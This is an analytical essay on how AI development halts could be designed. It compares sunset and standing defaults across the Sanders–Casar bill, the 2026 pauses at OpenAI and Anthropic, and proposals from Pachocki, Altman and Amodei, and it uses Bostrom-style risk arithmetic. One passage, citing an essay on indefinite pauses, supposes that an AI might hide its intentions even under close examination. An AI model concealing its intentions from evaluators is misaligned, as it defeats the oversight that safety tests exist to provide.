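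The sponsors' summary also leaves open who would declare the regulator ready. If the department decided, it would control the length of the pause. If the pause ended automatically once the regulator was ready, a company could start training, claim that the pause was over and defend itself in court. That would be very risky, since violators could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The EU's freeze on Russian reserves is similarly ambiguous.

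When the pause ended, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). They would therefore have less freedom than before the pause, and a regulator could keep a new model off the market by doing nothing.

The permanent ban would also remain, and its reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Under the summary's broader wording, a company might wait for the pause to end and then find that its next model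 was permanently banned.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but if the bill doesn't pass both houses before the present Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could veto it, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

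### Companies that halted alone

A company that pauses its own work cannot be outvoted, so a default rule has no deadlock to settle, and the company can also change the rule. In early September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted earlier promises by three companies to hold back if their technology outran their safeguards. Meta had said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development". Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause or delay new models, but dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026.

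OpenAI paused work on its models twice in 2026 and set different terms for ending each pause. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused training and much other work on its most capable models without giving an end date. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

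The September pause had the form of a standing halt, but the company that could end it was also losing money from it. OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Under a treaty, a standing halt protects its supporters against members who want to resume, but no other party could hold OpenAI to its pause if it changed its mind.

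Outsiders also cannot tell when a company has broken a condition of this kind, because they cannot check whether its managers are confident. By contrast, if OpenAI had resumed after twelve days of a two-week pause, anyone who learned of it could have said it had broken its word.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei announced on 30 November, combines a date with a condition. Pre-training, the first stage of training, is due to start in January unless the company is still dissatisfied with its progress on safety.

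Anthropic said the delay was a precaution, not a response to any incident. It wanted time to better protect its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to raise its alignment standards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). It moved dozens of employees to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*.

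As Amodei described it, the delay needs a new decision to continue past January, which makes it closer to a sunset halt. Starting to train also takes a decision, but by January the computers will probably be reserved and the research teams ready, so anyone who wants more time will have to argue for it. The date at least gives outsiders an occasion to ask what Anthropic has achieved, but they will have to take its answer largely on trust, because the test is whether the company is satisfied.

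Shares in Anthropic, which had recently gone public, were up 8 per cent after the announcement, HuffPost Greece reports, citing the Financial Times. Other news may have contributed, but investors do not seem to have objected to a six-week delay. They might react differently to a third or fourth extension.

### The proposals of November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also proposed rules for the whole industry that month. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI "achieves a certain concrete milestone". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

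Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. This could avoid one weakness of a compute cap. If researchers found a way to train equally good models with a third of the computing power, they could do more under a compute cap, but a perplexity limit would restrict them as much as before.

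Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable. The same article notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code.

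Read literally, Pachocki's proposal is a standing halt at each limit, because developers may not go further until they reach the milestone. One example he gave of a milestone was a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. But International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he did not settle what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it. If one laboratory announced that it had reached the milestone and another disagreed, there would be no vote or default to settle the dispute.

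Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in an essay on 30 November. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits would rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and a model without proof of safety would stay below it. No limit applies, however, until the companies agree on a first one. Diario TI points out that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

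Amodei published his own proposal a few hours earlier, in the second part of an essay on regulating the pace of AI. He wants a law rather than an agreement between companies, because he thinks self-regulation is not enough. Public agencies or licensed private testers would examine models and could block their training or deployment. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

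A waiting period normally ends when the time is up, and a power to block has an effect only if somebody uses it, so under either rule a slow or divided agency would let development continue. Under the Sanders bill, a slow agency would delay it. Amodei also wants developers to demonstrate better safety before they cross certain thresholds. This would put the burden back on developers if the law required an official to approve the evidence. As Diario TI describes it, his proposal does not settle what happens when the testers cannot agree or have not finished.

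| Text or halt | If nobody decides | Who decides | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Unclear after six months | Each laboratory, or governments | None beyond the minimum of six months |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Prohibition continues | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Halt continues | Council led by the United States and China | Development no longer catastrophically dangerous |
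| If Anyone Builds It, draft treaty | Treaty and cap continue; emergency changes lapse | All parties for the treaty; council majority for the cap | None stated |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Pause continues | Congress, the president and the new department | Working regulator with clear rules |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two-week pause ends | OpenAI | Two weeks pass |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Pause continues | OpenAI | OpenAI is confident in added safeguards |
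| Anthropic, November 2026 | Delay ends in January unless extended | Anthropic | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Limits stay, once companies have agreed on them | Not specified | Proof of adequate safeguards |
| Amodei's proposed law | Waiting period ends; no block takes effect | Public agencies or licensed testers | 60 to 90 days pass; safety evidence at some thresholds |

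## Choosing a default for an AI halt

Whoever drafts the next AI halt has to decide what happens if a vote deadlocks. A sunset halt may let companies resume training when it is unsafe, while a standing halt may keep them from training when it would be safe. The better default is the one with the lower expected harm, which depends on how likely each mistake is and how much damage it would do.

### The cost of a wrong default

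Let *r* be the chance that resuming is unsafe, *L* the loss if training then resumes, and *D* the cost of another term of halt when resuming would have been safe. In a deadlock, the sunset halt has an expected cost of *r* × *L* and the standing halt an expected cost of (1 − *r*) × *D*. The standing halt costs less when:

*r* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

If *L* is 50 times *D*, the standing halt is the better default whenever *r* is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If *L* is ten times *D*, *r* must be above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

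A deadlock is some evidence about *r*. If six to nine governments out of fifteen have studied the question honestly and still think training is too dangerous, 2 per cent would be a strangely low estimate of *r*. But governments may also support a halt because it holds back a rival, and votes cast for that reason are not evidence about safety.

Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, and they consider that unacceptable. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks this kind of argument neglects the people who would die during the wait. About 62 million people die every year, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 with superintelligence. Launching it immediately would then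 raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 per cent. His calculation uses the same formula, with a *D* of 1,360 years and an *L* of 40.

The 97 per cent comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, whereas a deadlocked council is choosing between now and another term. On Bostrom's assumptions, waiting one year costs the average person about 34 years of life if an immediate launch would have been safe, because roughly one person in forty dies during the year and misses the other 1,400. The benefit of waiting depends on how much safer the launch becomes in the meantime. Applying his assumptions to a one-year wait gives these results:

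| Share of the danger that the year removes | Risk above which the year is worth waiting |
|---|---|
| All of it | 2.4% |
| Half | 4.7% |
| A tenth | 20% |
| None | 97% |

A halt that halves the danger in a year is worth having even at a risk of 5 per cent, but a halt that produces no useful safety work is hard to justify by this measure at almost any risk. The simple formula leaves out this difference because it treats *L* as a loss that another term prevents, when the term may only postpone it. The formula also assumes that nobody could stop training again after resuming, so it may overstate *L*.

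Another omission is that a council may deadlock many times and incur *D* each time. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always finds that now is not quite the moment. He worries about this most when one dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion, controls the timing.

Bostrom's numbers are easy to dispute. If superintelligence added 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching would fall from 97 per cent to 33 per cent. He also says that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the calculation would justify killing 96 people in every 100 so that the other four could live for 1,400 years, which few people would accept.

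He also counts only people alive today. Including future generations makes *L* vastly larger, because extinction would prevent them from ever existing. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay, cites Bostrom's own earlier utilitarian calculation that a delay of over 10 million years could be worthwhile if it cut the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point. The essay rejects that calculation, partly because it treats living people as replaceable. Anyone who sets a default for an AI halt takes at least a rough position on how to weigh future generations against living people.

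Governments could agree on *r* and still vote differently. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. A country with many such people might therefore put a higher value on *D* than a young and comfortable one.

### Adoption and survival

The formula compares halts that already exist, but the default also affects whether states adopt a halt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a standing halt would be worth 6 if adopted and has a 30 per cent chance of adoption. A sunset halt would be worth only 4, because it might end too soon, but has a 60 per cent chance. The expected value is 1.8 for the standing halt and 2.4 for the sunset halt. The standing halt would need an adoption chance above 40 per cent to do better.

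Both chances look too high for now. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* notes that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

Once a halt is in force, the comparison can favour a standing halt instead. A sunset halt with a 90 per cent chance of passing each yearly renewal has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals. A standing halt with a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, through mass withdrawal or open defiance, has a 74 per cent chance of lasting ten years. These numbers are also invented, and the 4 in the earlier example should already allow for the risk of lapsing.

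Much of the difference comes from the one-year term. A sunset halt with a three-year term faces three renewals in ten years. If each has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the halt survives 73 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as the standing halt. But governments may be less willing to commit for three years than for one. If the chance of each renewal fell to 80 per cent, the halt would survive 51 per cent of the time.

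### What companies can build up before the date

A halt on training does not by itself stop companies from buying chips or researchers from finding better methods. Suppose methods keep improving threefold a year, the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, and the world's stock of suitable chips doubles each year, a rate chosen only for illustration. Developers could then do the equivalent of six times as much training after one year, 36 times after two and nearly 7,800 times after five. A real halt would probably slow both trends, since companies would have less reason to buy chips and researchers could not test their ideas in large training runs.

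A known expiry date encourages such a build-up, but some of it would also happen under a standing halt, because companies use many of the same chips to run existing models. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that this would make a standing halt harder to end, because people would foresee a sudden jump in ability and hesitate to lift the halt, which would make the eventual jump even larger.

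In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of the group, explains that the older chips would then go out of use, so nobody could use them to restart the race. If that worked, companies could not rush to train new models as soon as it became legal again, because they would first have to wait for new training chips.

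The plan depends on a very narrow supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on an earlier version of the treaty draft, Scher estimated that about three factories in the world produce the main component of AI chips, though he called this speculative. Such bottlenecks make a halt easier to enforce, but they also let the few countries that control them end it by restarting production.

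A halt's term also has to suit the speed of AI development. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026 and that, according to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Even a one-year term is therefore about as long as the largest usual gap between these rivals.

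A fixed compute cap loosens as methods improve, so a treaty could use different intervals for the halt and the cap. The halt might come up for renewal every three years, while the cap would fall by two thirds every year unless the council voted otherwise. Companies that wanted a looser cap would then have to win a vote instead of waiting for better methods.

### Evasion and exit under a halt without end

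Opponents who cannot lift a halt have reason to evade it, and evading an AI halt would probably get easier every year. Mint explains that a secret project to go well beyond today's best models would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to disguise their use as ordinary work. But if methods improved at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a task that takes 200,000 chips today would take about 800 in five years. The researchers say that how long a hardwired pause could last depends partly on training efficiency.

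*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* compares the incentive to break out of an AI halt to the incentive to become a tax haven. Governments have never eliminated tax havens, even though most want to, and the first country to break out of a halt might gain far more than any tax haven. The essay estimates that even if a ban on computer hardware raised its price elevenfold, technical progress might cancel the increase within about a decade. It also estimates, from the computing power of the human brain, that training a human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ operations, which is the cap that Scher and colleagues propose.

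The essay tentatively concludes that a halt of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because hardware would not keep getting cheaper at the historical rate if governments controlled the factories. Better AI methods are harder to prevent, since a small team can discover them. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous without limits on research, but they don't think governments should monitor them.

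Leaving a halt openly may be easier than cheating on it. Scher and colleagues admit that a country with a large stock of chips could leave their agreement and perhaps build superintelligence before others could respond. If governments had scrapped the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and enforcement to deal with a country that leaves.

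### Does a halt need an exit plan?

Some critics of the 2025 treaty draft say it has no real exit plan. They would rather slow development and keep control of it. Companies would keep building more capable systems for as long as people could control them, and researchers would use those systems to speed up safety work. These critics accept that a halt might have to last for decades, but they don't think it necessarily would. They also fear that a ban on AI research would hold back the work that could end the halt, which in the earlier table would mean a smaller share of the danger removed each year.

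The draft's defenders reply that its governing council can end the halt by changing the rules once researchers have good evidence that a system is safe, and that people writing in 2025 could only guess what that evidence will look like. This answer is reasonable as long as the council can reach a decision. If lifting the halt took ten votes out of fifteen, six governments could keep it in place however good the evidence was.

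Scher and colleagues are also sceptical that AI could do the safety research. They argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the hardest problems quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need to trust or control these systems, which they doubt is possible. They oppose waiting to halt until later because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. In his talk, Scher compared this to driving towards a cliff in fog.

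*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that developers are unlikely ever to meet a demand for proof of safety. An AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, so the proof might not arrive for decades. The essay therefore predicts that a temporary halt would be extended, and gives the example of Germany, whose three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. Its example of the 1958 nuclear test moratorium is weaker, because it treats the 1963 treaty as a continuation of that moratorium, which had collapsed in 1961.

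Supporters of a time-limited slowdown want it to happen when it would do the most good. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest in the first weeks and months after developers have a human-level system to study, and more slowly once they have solved the easier problems. In most of his scenarios, the best pause begins when developers first have such a system and lasts between a few months and a few years. He suggests that if the United States and China were level in AI development, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

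*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with American law and extending the limits to other countries later. It argues that this would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is much shorter than any of these pauses, though Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on the next one, except for safety work.

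A limited slowdown has critics on both sides. The technology entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy but says nothing about the officials who would have the power to stop it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate", as he writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

A short pause that begins late is also difficult to carry out. Somebody has to recognise the right moment, and a council would then have to adopt the pause within weeks, just when the companies had most to gain from continuing. A standing halt that begins early avoids this, but it starts before there is an advanced system to study, when, according to Bostrom, each month of safety work achieves less.

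### Designs between a sunset and a standing halt

A treaty can combine features of both defaults. The table shows what would happen under five designs if eight of the council's fifteen states wanted to continue the halt and seven wanted to end it. A decision needs ten votes unless the table gives another number.

| Design | Result with eight for the halt and seven against | What would change it |
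|---|---|---|
| Automatic renewal unless eight states object | Halt continues for another term | One more objection |
| Expiry into a cap | Companies may train up to the cap | Ten votes to change the cap or restore the halt |
| Eight votes keep the limits in force during talks, for up to six months | Halt continues for up to six months, then ends | Ten votes to renew |
| Monitoring continues after the limits expire | Training resumes, but inspectors stay | Ten votes to dismiss the inspectors |
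| Standing halt with one-year training permits | Halt continues without a permit | Three halt supporters voting for a permit |

Automatic renewal protects a halt from missed meetings and from arguments over the length of the next term. In the Arctic agreement, a single objection ends the fishing ban. If this council adopted that rule, any of the seven opponents could end the halt at the first renewal date. Requiring eight objections would prevent this, and an abstention would then help the halt. An undecided state would be best placed to exploit the eight-objection rule, because once seven have objected, it can ask both sides what they would offer for its decision.

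If a halt expires into a cap, companies cannot put all the chips and methods they have built up into one enormous training run. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, a moderate cap also gives whoever drafts the next proposal less power than a full halt or no cap would. A state whose companies have the best training methods might welcome expiry, because those companies could do more than their rivals under the same cap. The cap would also have to fall each year as training methods improve.

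Governments sometimes agree to continue a halt but run out of time, as WTO members did in Yaoundé. A clause that keeps the limits in force during talks gives governments more time. The six-month maximum stops the halt's supporters from extending the talks indefinitely, which would in practice let the eight votes needed for an extension replace the ten needed for renewal. The eight-vote rule stops an opponent from ending the limits by walking out, which it could do if the treaty let the limits end whenever the talks broke down. The clause would not persuade seven states that want to train, though, and their companies can spend the six months preparing.

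If monitoring continues after the limits expire, an accidental lapse is easier to reverse. Governments would still know where the chips were and who was training what, so they would have evidence for a new vote and could restore the halt without having to find the chips again. Scher and colleagues warn that verification could leak sensitive information, and a government might use inspections to learn about its rivals' technology. Once training was lawful, companies would have more secrets to protect and would press their governments to keep inspectors out. The inspectors' budget would therefore also need to continue by default, since seven opponents could otherwise block it.

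Expiring permits suit a standing halt whose supporters might allow some training but fear that they could never stop it again. Bloc A in the two-period example agreed to a temporary permission for this reason. On the council, the seven opponents of the halt need three more votes, which may be easier to win for one training run than for lifting the whole halt. The halt could then be lifted gradually, as its critics want. But six states can still block every permit, so some of them might demand permits for their own companies in return for their votes.

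The council would also need a way to decide who deserves a permit. Bostrom models a decision-maker who launches when safety tests go well and waits when they don't. A fixed date can't respond to test results in this way. In his model, a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe passes any one test 90 per cent of the time. If the system didn't change between tests, it would pass five in a row 59 per cent of the time. A system with a 20 per cent chance would do so 33 per cent of the time, and one with an 80 per cent chance almost never. Such tests could keep out the worst systems but would let through many that the council would consider too dangerous.

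Because a model outlasts the permit it was trained under, the treaty could require the company to stop using it or to hand it over to inspectors. If somebody has already stolen or secretly copied the weights, neither requirement would restore the halt as it was before the permit.
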